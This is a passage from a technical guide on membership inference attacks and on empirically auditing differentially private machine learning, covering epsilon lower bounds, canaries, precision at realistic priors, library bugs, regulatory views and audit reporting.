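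Yeom and colleagues earlier proved a looser limit, which is that the advantage is at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$ when $\delta$ is zero. Their argument amounts to using only the mirror-image inequality and replacing the share of members that the attack misses with its largest possible value, 1. The table compares the limits for $\delta$ near zero.

| ε | Highest accuracy | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest advantage | Yeom and colleagues' limit on advantage |
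|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% | 0.46 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.74% | 0.76 | 6.39 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5.5% | 0.96 | 53.6 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.999 | 2,980 |

Advantage can't exceed 1, so Yeom and colleagues' limit rules out no attack once $\varepsilon$ is above 0.69. The tighter limit is still useful at $\varepsilon = 1$, particularly for an attacker who must avoid false positives. At an FPR of 0.1%, an attack can identify at most about three of every thousand members. At $\varepsilon = 8$, neither limit rules out a nearly perfect attack.

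These are upper bounds on an attacker's success. The proof has to hold even for an attacker who knows every training record except one. Humphries and colleagues call this attacker unrealistically strong, and an ordinary attacker may be much less successful.

### Turning the inequality round

An auditor who has measured an attack's two rates can solve the same inequalities for $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}},\;\; \ln\frac{1 - \text{FPR} - \delta}{1 - \text{TPR}}\right\}$$

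An auditor who has only the balanced accuracy $A$ can use

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{A - \delta}{1 - A}$$

Song and colleagues' threshold attack was 57.43% accurate against a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, which supports a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of only about 0.30. Its 74.89% accuracy against the network with worst-case robust training supports a bound of about 1.09. An attack that finds 8% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, roughly what LiRA achieved on CIFAR-10, supports a bound of $\ln 80$, or about 4.4.

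At that operating point, the attack with a TPR of 8% has a balanced accuracy of just under 54%. An auditor who put that accuracy into the second formula would get only 0.16.

All these figures treat the measured rates as exact, which they aren't.

### Allowing for sampling error

Suppose the clinic's auditor fixes the threshold, then trains 500 models with a canary in the data and 500 without it. The attack reports the canary as present in 40 of the models trained with it and in none of those trained without it. The measured TPR is 8% and the measured FPR is zero, so the formula gives an infinite $\varepsilon$. But the true FPR could still be above zero, even though 500 trials produced no false positives.

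The auditor needs an upper limit on the FPR. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of no false positives in 500 trainings would be $(1-p)^{500}$. This falls to 5% at $p = 0.60\%$, so 0.60% is the one-sided 95% upper limit. The auditor also needs a lower limit on the TPR. A true rate of 6.1% would produce 40 or more detections only 5% of the time, so 6.1% is the lower limit. Statisticians call these Clopper–Pearson limits. Together they give

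$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.061 - \delta}{0.0060} \approx 2.3$$

Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the auditor can be at least 90% confident in the result. For 95% confidence overall, the auditor would use 97.5% limits on both rates, which lowers the bound on $\varepsilon$ to about 2.1. Either way, the audit refutes a claim that the training satisfies $\varepsilon = 1$, but it neither refutes nor confirms a claim of $\varepsilon = 4$.

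The number of trainings also caps the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ that an audit can establish. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) calculate in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* that with 500 trainings of each kind and 99% confidence, even an attack that is never wrong can show only that $\varepsilon \ge 4.54$. To show that $\varepsilon \ge 8$ with one-sided 95% limits, a perfect attack would need nearly 9,000 trainings of each kind. An audit that reports 4.5 may have reached its cap, so its report should state the cap.

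The threshold must also come from separate trials, and Jagielski and colleagues trained 1,000 further models just to choose it.

### Crafted canaries and repeated training

Differential privacy covers every pair of training sets that differ in one record, so an auditor can choose the record that is easiest to detect. The choice depends on how the training method protects records. DP-SGD limits each record's gradient to a fixed maximum length, then adds normally distributed noise to the average over the batch.

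A badly chosen canary can make a training method look far more private than it is. Jagielski and colleagues first tried a standard attack on image classifiers, which adds a small pattern to the corner of some training images. They used it to audit classifiers of clothing images trained with shortened gradients but no noise, a method with no formal privacy guarantee. The lower bound on epsilon was still no higher than 0.11, because shortening the gradients had weakened the attack.

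Their own canary lies in the direction in which the training data vary least, where even a short gradient stands out, and it carries the label to which a model assigns the lowest probability. With no noise and fixed starting weights, the audit detected this canary every time and reached the cap of 4.54. On a shopping model with a proven $\varepsilon$ of 4, the canary gave a lower bound of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for ordinary membership inference on real records.

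Inserting several copies strengthens the signal, but $k$ copies can change the probabilities by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so the auditor must divide the result by $k$.

The starting weights also affected the lower bound on $\varepsilon$. For a clothing classifier with a proven $\varepsilon$ of 4 and a maximum gradient length of 1, the lower bound was 0.75 with fixed starting weights, 0.20 with the usual random ones and 0.10 with random ones of twice the usual spread. The proof holds for any fixed start, so the proven $\varepsilon$ is no lower when the start is random. The experiment can't establish whether the random start protects the records or only defeats this canary.

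Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) investigated that ambiguity in *Adversary Instantiation*, starting with the simplest attacker, who sees only the model's outputs and applies a threshold to the loss of a random record. Against CIFAR-10 models with a proven $\varepsilon$ of 4, this attack had a TPR of 1.7% and an FPR of 0.2%. Those rates give an $\varepsilon$ of 2.1 if sampling error is ignored, but the lower bound was only 0.31 with confidence limits for 1,000 trials.

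To find out whether the gap between 0.31 and 4 came from a weak attack, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker more power one step at a time:

- a malicious input instead of a random record
- access to every intermediate model
- a fresh malicious input after each pass through the data
- direct control of the canary's gradient
- control of the whole training set

With all these powers, the lower bound matched the proven $\varepsilon$. Access to the intermediate models added surprisingly little.

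The proof for DP-SGD therefore doesn't overstate the leak to the attacker it assumes. Early proofs gave $\varepsilon$ values far above 10,000 for accurate neural networks, and later proofs lowered them to below 10 for the same algorithm. Because the attack result matches the proven $\varepsilon$, new proofs can't lower $\varepsilon$ further without assuming a weaker attacker. The leak to someone who sees only the finished model may well be smaller than the proven $\varepsilon$ suggests, but a low attack result doesn't prove this.

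### Two training runs, and then one

Training a large model thousands of times is infeasible. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of training runs to two by using what they knew about the noise. The auditor sees every update to the weights and inserts a chosen gradient into some of them.

They measure leakage with Gaussian differential privacy, which has a single parameter, $\mu$. A training method satisfies it if detecting a record is at least as hard as telling whether a number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or from one centred on $\mu$, both with a standard deviation of 1. An attack then gives the lower bound

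$$\mu \ge \Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve.

In the clinic's audit, the limits of 6.1% and 0.60% give a $\mu$ of at least 0.97, which converts to an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.2 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The direct method gave 2.3 from the same thousand models. The first figure is higher because the auditor assumes the leakage follows a normal curve and uses that curve to infer how often very rare outcomes occur without observing any. If the assumption is wrong, only the 2.3 is still supported.

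With this method, Nasr and colleagues obtained lower bounds close to the proven $\varepsilon$ on ordinary datasets, not only specially built ones. They also found errors in private training code that earlier audits had missed. The drawback is that the auditor needs access to the training process while it runs.

Steinke and colleagues need only one training run because they put many canaries into one model's training data, rather than training many models with and without a single canary. Their method also works with only the model's outputs.

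1. Prepare a set of canaries and toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train one model on the real data and the included canaries.
3. Rank all the canaries by score. Guess "included" for a fixed number at the top and "left out" for a fixed number at the bottom, and make no guess about the rest.
4. Find the smallest $\varepsilon$ that could plausibly produce that many correct guesses.

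The guesses aren't independent trials, because the canaries all affect the same model. Treating the canaries as one group would be valid but useless, because the guarantee for a group of $m$ records is $m$ times weaker.

The coin tosses solve this problem, and the argument is simplest when $\delta$ is zero. Even someone who knows the finished model and the coin toss for every other canary can guess the remaining toss correctly with a probability of at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, because differential privacy limits the odds to $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1. This bound holds for every canary, whatever happened to the others. The auditor can therefore compare the number of correct guesses with the number of heads from a coin that lands heads with that maximum probability.

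If an auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right, then with 95% confidence the probability of a correct guess is at least 83.6%, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of at least 1.6. Even 100 correct guesses would only show that $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.5, so a one-run audit needs many canaries that are easy to detect.

### Better canaries and better use of them

When many canaries are put into one model, they can interfere with each other. If two canaries are similar, training on one also lowers the loss on the other, so the auditor may guess that both were in the data. This interference helps explain why one-run audits usually give weaker results than audits with many runs. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) try to reduce it in *Detectability without Interference*.

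Their method first estimates how much each training record affects its own score and the scores of others. It picks records with a high ratio of the first effect to the second, then adjusts them so that the model's internal representations of them point in different directions. In tests on three image datasets, the resulting canaries produced higher leakage estimates than earlier canaries for one-run audits, and crafting them took up to 100 times less computation. Earlier crafting methods took so much computation that they could cancel out the benefit of training only once.

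Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, raise a different objection to the one-run method, which is that turning each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess discards information about the strength of the evidence. For auditors who can see inside DP-SGD training, they sum the canary signals instead. The normalized sum approaches a normal distribution, and using it gives tighter lower bounds from the same single run.

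Canaries for language models have to be unusual enough to detect but ordinary enough for the model to learn. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generated them with a language model set to choose unlikely words more often. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 model on Enron emails, with 3,000 canaries in the training data and another 3,000 held back. They scored each canary by subtracting its log-probability under the original model from its log-probability under the fine-tuned one. These canaries were easier to detect than earlier designs when the fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights. Generating them requires no access to the private emails, so an auditor can read them or insert them repeatedly without exposing anyone.

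Mitchell and colleagues also audit synthetic text that a company might release in place of the model. They train a second model on the synthetic text and test whether it gives higher probabilities to the canaries from the original training data. Even if no single synthetic email contains a recognizable phrase from a canary, the canary may slightly change the wording of thousands of emails, and the second model can pick up that change. They report leakage as an estimate of $\mu$, mostly for models with no formal guarantee, so their results are useful for comparing risks but don't test a claimed $\varepsilon$.

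### Successive releases of a model

An attacker may have several versions of a model. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) shows why this matters with a system that publishes only an average. Suppose the clinic adds ten patients a month and publishes the average age of all its patients so far. If the average is 50 after four months and 51 after five, anyone can work out that the patients who joined in the fifth month have an average age of $5 \times 51 - 4 \times 50 = 55$. An attacker looking for one of them then only has to find that person's effect among ten patients instead of fifty. Later averages add nothing to this attack, and for an attacker who sees only the latest average, the signal gets weaker every month.

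The same idea applies approximately to trained models. The auditor inserts the canary before a known release and compares that release with the previous one. If the auditor can see only the model's outputs, the score is how much the canary's loss fell. If the auditor can see the weights, the auditor checks whether they moved in the direction expected from the canary's gradient.

Michel and colleagues tested this on clothing classifiers trained with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$, with 1,900 rounds for each audit. As the number of releases grew, only the attack on the weights kept a lower bound above zero. For that attack, canaries inserted in later phases gave tighter bounds.

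To choose a threshold, they use 100 separate rounds to set 99 candidates, calculate confidence limits at each, and report the highest lower bound. Because picking the highest of 99 bounds raises the chance of error, they divide the permitted error probability among all the thresholds and both error rates.

### Bugs in privacy libraries

A proof of differential privacy doesn't cover software that departs from the algorithm it analyzes. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Their tool tests the code itself rather than attacking a finished model. It runs the code on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers, and makes every noisy step return the same result in both runs. If anything else in the program differs, private data has leaked into a part that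 should not depend on it. The tool also checks whether the input to each noisy step changed by more than the code allows for.

Some of the mistakes were small and had large consequences:

- SmartNoise's code for covariances limited extreme values in the data, then calculated the result from the original data. One extreme record could change the answer by far more than the noise was meant to hide.
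- Synthcity's code could set the amount of noise to zero.
- MOSTLY AI's code could apply two noisy steps to the same column and count only one, so the true cost was $2\varepsilon$ when the software reported $\varepsilon$.
- Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, used the exact number of training records in a calculation. Under the version of differential privacy where one dataset has an extra record, that number is itself private.

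An attack on the finished model could easily miss the Opacus error, which matters mainly for small datasets. Even a successful attack wouldn't identify the faulty line of code. But the tool tests only the datasets and program paths that the auditor tries, so a clean result doesn't prove the code correct. Cebere and colleagues found no violations in several libraries, including TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy. They stopped at the first bug in each implementation they tested, so the true number of bugs may be higher.

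### When the records depend on one another

An attack can exceed the accuracy ceiling even when the proof and the software are both correct. The ceiling applies to Yeom and colleagues' experiment, which draws members and non-members independently from the same population. Humphries and colleagues object that real training sets often aren't drawn this way. For example, a developer might train on patients from one hospital, while the non-members an attacker encounters come from others.

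In the worst case, all $n$ records in the training set are copies of one another. Replacing one hospital's data with another's then changes every record, so the limit on the ratio of probabilities rises from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{n\varepsilon}$. With 1,000 records and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the limit is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Humphries and colleagues measured the effect with ordinary threshold and shadow-model attacks. They divided US census records into two clusters of dissimilar people, trained a model on one cluster and took the non-members from the other. The attacks were nearly perfect when $\varepsilon$ was 1 or more. A milder imbalance also had a large effect. When the non-members were half men and half women, a model trained only on women with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ was about as vulnerable as a model trained on equal numbers of men and women without privacy protection.

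The clusters are artificial, but the problem also arose with real divisions in the data. On heart disease data from four hospitals and institutions, the attacks had a clearly higher advantage when the model was trained on one and tested against the others than when the patients were shuffled first. The increase was smaller for a region of Texas hospitals. Even after shuffling, the advantage on the heart data was slightly above the ceiling. Humphries and colleagues suspect this is because the datasets were small and no patient could be both a member and a non-member, although the theorem allows this.

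They stress that none of this means differential privacy is broken. The definition compares training with and without a patient's file, keeping all other files the same. If the model is more confident about everyone from her hospital, it will be so whether or not her file is included. An attacker who calls her a member for that reason is relying on information from the other patients' files. He would also call patients from her hospital members if the developer had left their files out, and the ceiling still holds when those patients serve as the non-members, if the records are otherwise independent. The patient may still be harmed by what the attacker concludes, but withholding her file would have changed the chance of that conclusion only within the limits set by $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

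*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) defines membership relative to a larger parent dataset, whose records may depend on one another.

An auditor who finds an accuracy above the ceiling should therefore check where the non-members came from before reporting a bug. Deciding by coin toss whether each canary enters the training set avoids the problem.

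Dependence between records from the same person needs a different remedy. If a patient has five files in the clinic's training set and the guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ applies to each file, then for the patient as a whole $\varepsilon$ is 5, $\delta$ is about 86 times larger, and the accuracy ceiling rises from 73.1% to 99.3%. The clinic can prevent this by treating all of a patient's files as a single record when it limits their influence on the model and calculates $\varepsilon$.

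## Judging the real threat and reporting the result

The accuracies and ceilings for Yeom and colleagues' experiment assume that half of the records an attacker tests are members. An insurer's applicants are unlikely to be split so evenly. Suppose it has files on 20,000 applicants, only 200 of whom were in the clinic's training set. Non-members then outnumber members 99 to 1, so even a fairly low false positive rate produces far more false accusations than correct ones.

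### Precision when members are rare

The membership prior, $\pi$, is the share of members among the people the attacker might test. Precision, the share of flagged people who really are members, depends on it:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Yeom and colleagues' average-loss threshold found 99% of members on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of about 44%. The table applies those two rates to 20,000 people.

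| Membership prior | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,900 | 4,365 | 69% |
| 10% | 1,980 | 7,857 | 20% |
| 1% | 198 | 8,643 | 2% |

The balanced accuracy is 78% in every row, because neither rate depends on the prior. But at a prior of 1%, a flag raises an applicant's chance of being a member to only 2.2%. The attack is much better at ruling out membership. Of the 11,159 applicants it doesn't flag, only two are members.

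The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds. When the attack flags a record, the odds that the record is a member are multiplied by TPR/FPR, which is about 2.3 for this attack. To reach a precision of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, an attacker needs a ratio of 19 at a prior of 50%, 171 at 10% and 1,881 at 1%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio can't exceed 1,000, so even an attack that found every member would have a precision of only 91% at a prior of 1%.

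When $\delta$ is zero, differential privacy caps TPR/FPR at $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, no attack can have a precision above 23% at a prior of 10%, or above 2.7% at a prior of 1%. With $\varepsilon = 4$, the limits are 86% and 36%.

Jayaraman and colleagues proposed adjusting precision for the prior, the share of candidates who are members. With ten non-members for every member, the precision of their best loss threshold on the shopping model would drop from 73% to about 21%. Their more selective attack, which accepts only a narrow band of losses, lost much less precision. Jebreel and colleagues report that its precision on shopping data was 98.0% with equal groups and 97.5% when members made up 9% of candidates. On news articles, the best precision fell from 100% to 93%. An attacker can therefore be right about most of the people they flag even when members are rare, although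 this attack misses nearly all members.

The prior depends on the attacker's situation, not on the model. An insurer that knows an applicant lives near the clinic and has regular blood tests might start from a prior of 10%, while another insurer might start from 0.1%. An auditor can't know which prior applies, so they should report the precision for several.

### LiRA under less favourable conditions

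Jebreel's group also tested how well LiRA works for an outsider. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* changes four parts of the usual evaluation:

- The target models overfit less. The team used more varied image alterations and other standard measures against overfitting, and in some tests started from a network already trained on ImageNet.
- The attacker sets the threshold using shadow models only, by finding the right threshold for each one and taking the median.
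- The priors include 10% and 1% as well as 50%.
- The team repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds, to see whether LiRA flagged the same images.

For each dataset and training recipe, they trained 256 models and attacked each one using the others as shadow models. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at a target false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training recipe | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | TPR | Precision at 50% prior | at 10% | at 1% |
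|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 93.6% | 71 | 10.2% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| More measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.8% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| The same, with pre-training | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.6% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

The better models leaked less, though the measures against overfitting lowered test accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-100 and nearly two on shopping data. Pre-training more than made up for the loss on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 69% to 84%.

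Using a threshold from shadow models made almost no difference for the original recipe. At a prior of 10%, precision was 92.0% with a threshold fitted to the target and 91.9% with one from shadow models. The low prior and the reduced overfitting account for most of the decline in the table.

The threshold matters more at a false positive rate of 0.001%. With 25,000 non-members, that rate allows only 0.25 false positives, so a threshold fitted to the target has to exclude every non-member. The measured precision is then 100% at any prior and can't be used to predict how the attack would do on other people. With borrowed thresholds and a prior of 10%, average precision was 99.5% for the original recipe, 90.9% with more measures against overfitting and 70.8% with pre-training.

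Even these averages may overstate the attack's precision. Each is the mean precision of 256 separate attacks, and an attack with no false positives counts as 100% precise however few members it finds. For the pre-trained models, the average true and false positive rates were 0.084% and 0.017%. With a prior of 10%, the formula gives a precision of about 35% for these rates, half the reported average. This is closer to the precision an attacker should expect when the model is unknown.

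Some reported reductions in leakage are overstated. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the measures against overfitting reduced the standard LiRA attack's true positive rate 16-fold, from 3.96% to 0.25%. But a version of LiRA that uses one standard deviation for all records still found 0.69% of members, so an attacker who switched to it would face only about a sixfold reduction.

The repeated runs suggest that a single run does not give a reliable list of exposed people. A developer who protected only the images flagged in one run would miss many that another run would have flagged. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, two runs agreed on about half of the images that either one flagged. Across all 12 runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 (7.6%) in every run. At 0.1%, the overlap was 15.2%. Requiring agreement among 12 runs is a strict standard, because the overlap can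 only shrink as runs are added.

LiRA's ranking of the images varied less between runs than its list of flagged images. The correlation between rankings from different runs averaged 0.83, and about 70% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% from one run to another stayed in the top 3%. An auditor choosing records for further testing should therefore include a generous number of top-ranked records or combine several runs. The instability comes from retraining, and as the team points out, it doesn't mean that a particular released model is safe.

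The ratio of test loss to training loss is a useful check on vulnerability that requires no extra work. Across 41 configurations, LiRA did much worse against models with a ratio below 2. However, the ratio doesn't reliably show which of two models with similar ratios is more vulnerable. On CIFAR-100, pre-trained models had a higher ratio than models without pre-training (1.84 against 1.50), yet LiRA found fewer of their members.

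### Five conditions for a real threat

In a critical review, Jebreel and colleagues go further and argue that membership inference is a weak threat in practice. They set five conditions that an attack on a classifier must meet together, and checked 13 well-known attacks on the datasets their inventors used, which gave 61 attack-dataset pairs.

| Condition | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive disclosure | Membership reveals something confidential with certainty, to an attacker with plausible knowledge | No attack reveals a confidential field with certainty |
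| No overfitting | Training accuracy at most 10 points above test accuracy | 10 of 37 pairs with enough information |
| Competitive model | Test accuracy within 5% of the best known | 12 of 50 pairs with enough information |
| Reliable inference | Almost no false positives, and at least 95% precision at a 10% prior | 16 of 61 pairs |
| Affordable attack | Low or moderate computing cost | 5 of 13 attacks |

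No attack met the last four conditions together on any dataset. One came close on handwritten digits, but it identified only one member and needed 50 extra models. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that developers who rely on these attacks to measure privacy may overestimate the risk and sacrifice accuracy for protection they don't need. They also note that in healthcare, losing even 1% of a model's performance can have serious consequences.

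Critics rightly point out that many published attacks succeeded against models no one would deploy, partly because researchers trained the target on only half of the data and kept the rest for shadow models. A developer shouldn't assume that a well-trained model leaks as much as those targets did.

The first condition rests on the "membership paradox". If a training set covers a whole population, everyone already knows who is in it. If it doesn't, someone outside the training set might share the attributes that the attacker knows, so the attacker can't be certain whose record was used. An attacker can therefore be certain about a confidential field only when membership is already known.

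This argument doesn't protect the clinic's patients. The clinic treats only some of the people in its region, so membership is secret, and revealing it would also reveal the diagnosis, as the review acknowledges. The only remaining protection is the chance that two people have the same record, which is small when the record contains an age, a weight, a set of blood counts and a medical history.

The cost condition is also stricter than it looks, because it counts any attack that needs two or more extra models as expensive, however small the models are. In the group's own LiRA experiments, training one CIFAR-10 model took about seven minutes and training all 256 took about 29 hours, which an insurer could afford. The condition makes much more sense for a very large language model, because most attackers can't afford even one training run.

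The review overstates the attacks' reliability when it treats a measured false positive rate of zero as proof that they are reliable at any prior. If an attack finds 2% of members and flags none of 10,000 non-members, its true false positive rate could still be 0.03%. At a prior of 1%, its precision could then be as low as 40%.

### Why an auditor may assume a stronger attacker

An outsider has to guess the prior, train shadow models on imperfect data and use a threshold set elsewhere. An auditor may be justified in giving the attacker the information an outsider lacks, because the developer can't know who will attack the model and can't recall the weights once they are public. But it is a mistake to present the resulting figure as the chance that a real insurer would identify a real applicant.

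Averages also hide the people who are most exposed. The most exposed CIFAR-10 image in Aerni and colleagues' experiments had a detection rate of 99.9% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If those rates apply to that record, a flag on it is 99% reliable at a prior of 10% and still 91% reliable at a prior of 1%. The problem isn't limited to small photographs, since some patients in Knolle and colleagues' clinical results were identifiable almost every time. Such a patient couldn't plausibly deny having been in the data, even if the attack's average precision were low.

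Attacks also improve, as when LiRA outperformed the common loss threshold. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tested only those two attacks, on small and medium-sized classifiers, so its results can't rule out a better attack on the same well-trained models. The team concedes that the leak can return if data is scarce or unbalanced, or if an attacker has access to the model's weights. Hospitals often have scarce and unbalanced data. For such cases, the team recommends combining LiRA-style tests with a formal guarantee.

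The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Precision at a realistic prior is the right measure of what one kind of outsider learns from a flag. Results for the most exposed records under a strong attack are the better guide to whether the model is fit to release. A developer needs both, since precision alone doesn't show whether a few patients are in serious danger, and relying only on the results for the most exposed records may overstate the danger to everyone else.

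### What authorities ask for

In the EU, an anonymous model falls outside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Opinion 28/2024 of the EDPB, national authorities judge claims of anonymity case by case, and a developer can't presume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, and of someone obtaining such data by querying it, intentionally or not.

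Under the GDPR, the assessment has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology. This gives Jebreel and colleagues some support, because an attack that needs thousands of training runs on private hospital data may not count as reasonably likely. But the standard applies to each person in the data, so a low average precision isn't enough to meet it.

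France's data protection authority, CNIL, interprets the opinion to mean that a developer who wants to treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous must very often show that the model resists attempts to extract information about that data (*Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)*, 2026). CNIL also finalised recommendations on AI development in July 2025 that clarify, among other things, how the GDPR applies to models, according to its *Artificial intelligence* page.

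The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regard membership inference as a possible breach of the confidentiality of training data, according to Jebreel and colleagues.

CNIL has also helped to build software for the tests. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced the project, Privacy Auditing of AI Models, on 26 June and planned for it to last 18 months. PEReN, a French government unit that specialises in digital regulation, leads the development. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks, a research project led by the computer science institute Inria provides the scientific direction, and CNIL steers the work and supplies the legal framework. The partners started the project because research on these attacks is scattered, much of the code exists only for experiments, and companies have no common way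 to run the tests.

The partners published the first version on 7 December 2026, as Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, reported. CNIL put it on its website the next day, according to Aubard (2026), in *PANAME*. About thirty companies had tried it beforehand. An audit has five steps:

1. Connect to the model, either on the auditor's own machine or over the internet.
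2. Set up the datasets.
3. Run the attack.
4. Calculate the measures of risk.
5. Generate a report.

The PANAME library covers membership inference, training data reconstruction, and attribute inference, in which an attacker uses the model to fill in a missing field of someone's record. It can work with a model's outputs alone or with its internals, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*.

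CNIL warns, in a passage Aubard quotes, that a negative audit result can't definitively rule out every risk of a leak. A common tool makes audits easier to compare, but the auditor still has to choose the non-members and the attack. CNIL's call for testers shows why those choices matter. It describes a confidence near 100% on someone's file as a strong clue that the model trained on it, because a model is less confident on unfamiliar data. That difference in confidence holds on average, but often not for typical patients. The call also describes shadow models as a way to confirm the clue, and its application form asked companies whether they could supply any.

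Testing a model that may have trained on personal data can itself count as processing personal data under the GDPR. In its call, CNIL required the testers to restrict access, work in a secure environment, keep a record of what they did and base no decision about any individual on the results.

### What an audit report should state

To interpret an attack's accuracy, a reader needs to know what kind of attacker the auditor assumed and which records the auditor tested. The table uses invented figures to show what the clinic's auditor might report.

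| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | The attacker sees all the probabilities, holds the patient's complete file and can train shadow models on similar data, but doesn't have the weights. |
| Data split | After removing duplicates, we tossed a coin for each of 10,000 patients. 5,000 went into training and 5,000 stayed out. A classifier that saw only the files couldn't tell the groups apart. |
| Scores | Loss; LiRA with 128 shadow models. The correct-classification baseline is 52%. |
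| Threshold | Loss: chosen on half of the patients and tested on the other half. LiRA: set from shadow models, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.1%. |
| Average result | The loss threshold is 54% accurate, with a 95% interval of 52.6% to 55.4%. |
| Low false positive rate | LiRA flagged 60 members (1.2%) and 5 non-members (0.1%). Precision is 92% at a prior of 50%, 57% at 10% and 11% at 1%. |
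| Worst records | We used 100 retrained models to pick the most exposed patients and another 100 to measure their risk. LiRA was right about 12 patients more than 95% of the time. |
| Claim supported | An outsider with this access can detect that some patients were in the training set. The results don't support a claim of anonymity. |

The precision figures need intervals too. Five false positives among 5,000 non-members are compatible with an underlying false positive rate of about 0.03% to 0.23%. At a prior of 10%, precision could therefore be between 36% and 80%, even if the true positive rate is exactly 1.2%. Reporting 57% without that range would greatly overstate the certainty of an estimate that depends on five falsely flagged patients.

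The report should state how many patients are in the most exposed group and what they have in common, such as a rare diagnosis. A list of their names would disclose what the clinic is trying to protect, so the auditor should keep it under the same controls as the patient files. The report should also state that these results describe the training method and not the released model.

If the developer also claims differential privacy, the report should state $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, whether they apply to a file or to a whole patient, and which version of the definition the developer used. It should list this proven limit separately from any lower bound on $\varepsilon$ that the auditor obtained by attack. It should also state which release of the model the auditor tested.

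Auditors need to word their reports most carefully when they find nothing. Suppose the loss threshold had been 50.4% accurate, with an interval of 49.0% to 51.8%, and the auditor had run no other attack. The auditor could then report that this threshold, applied to the model's confidences, is probably less than 52% accurate on patients like these, but not that the model doesn't leak or that no patient is at risk.
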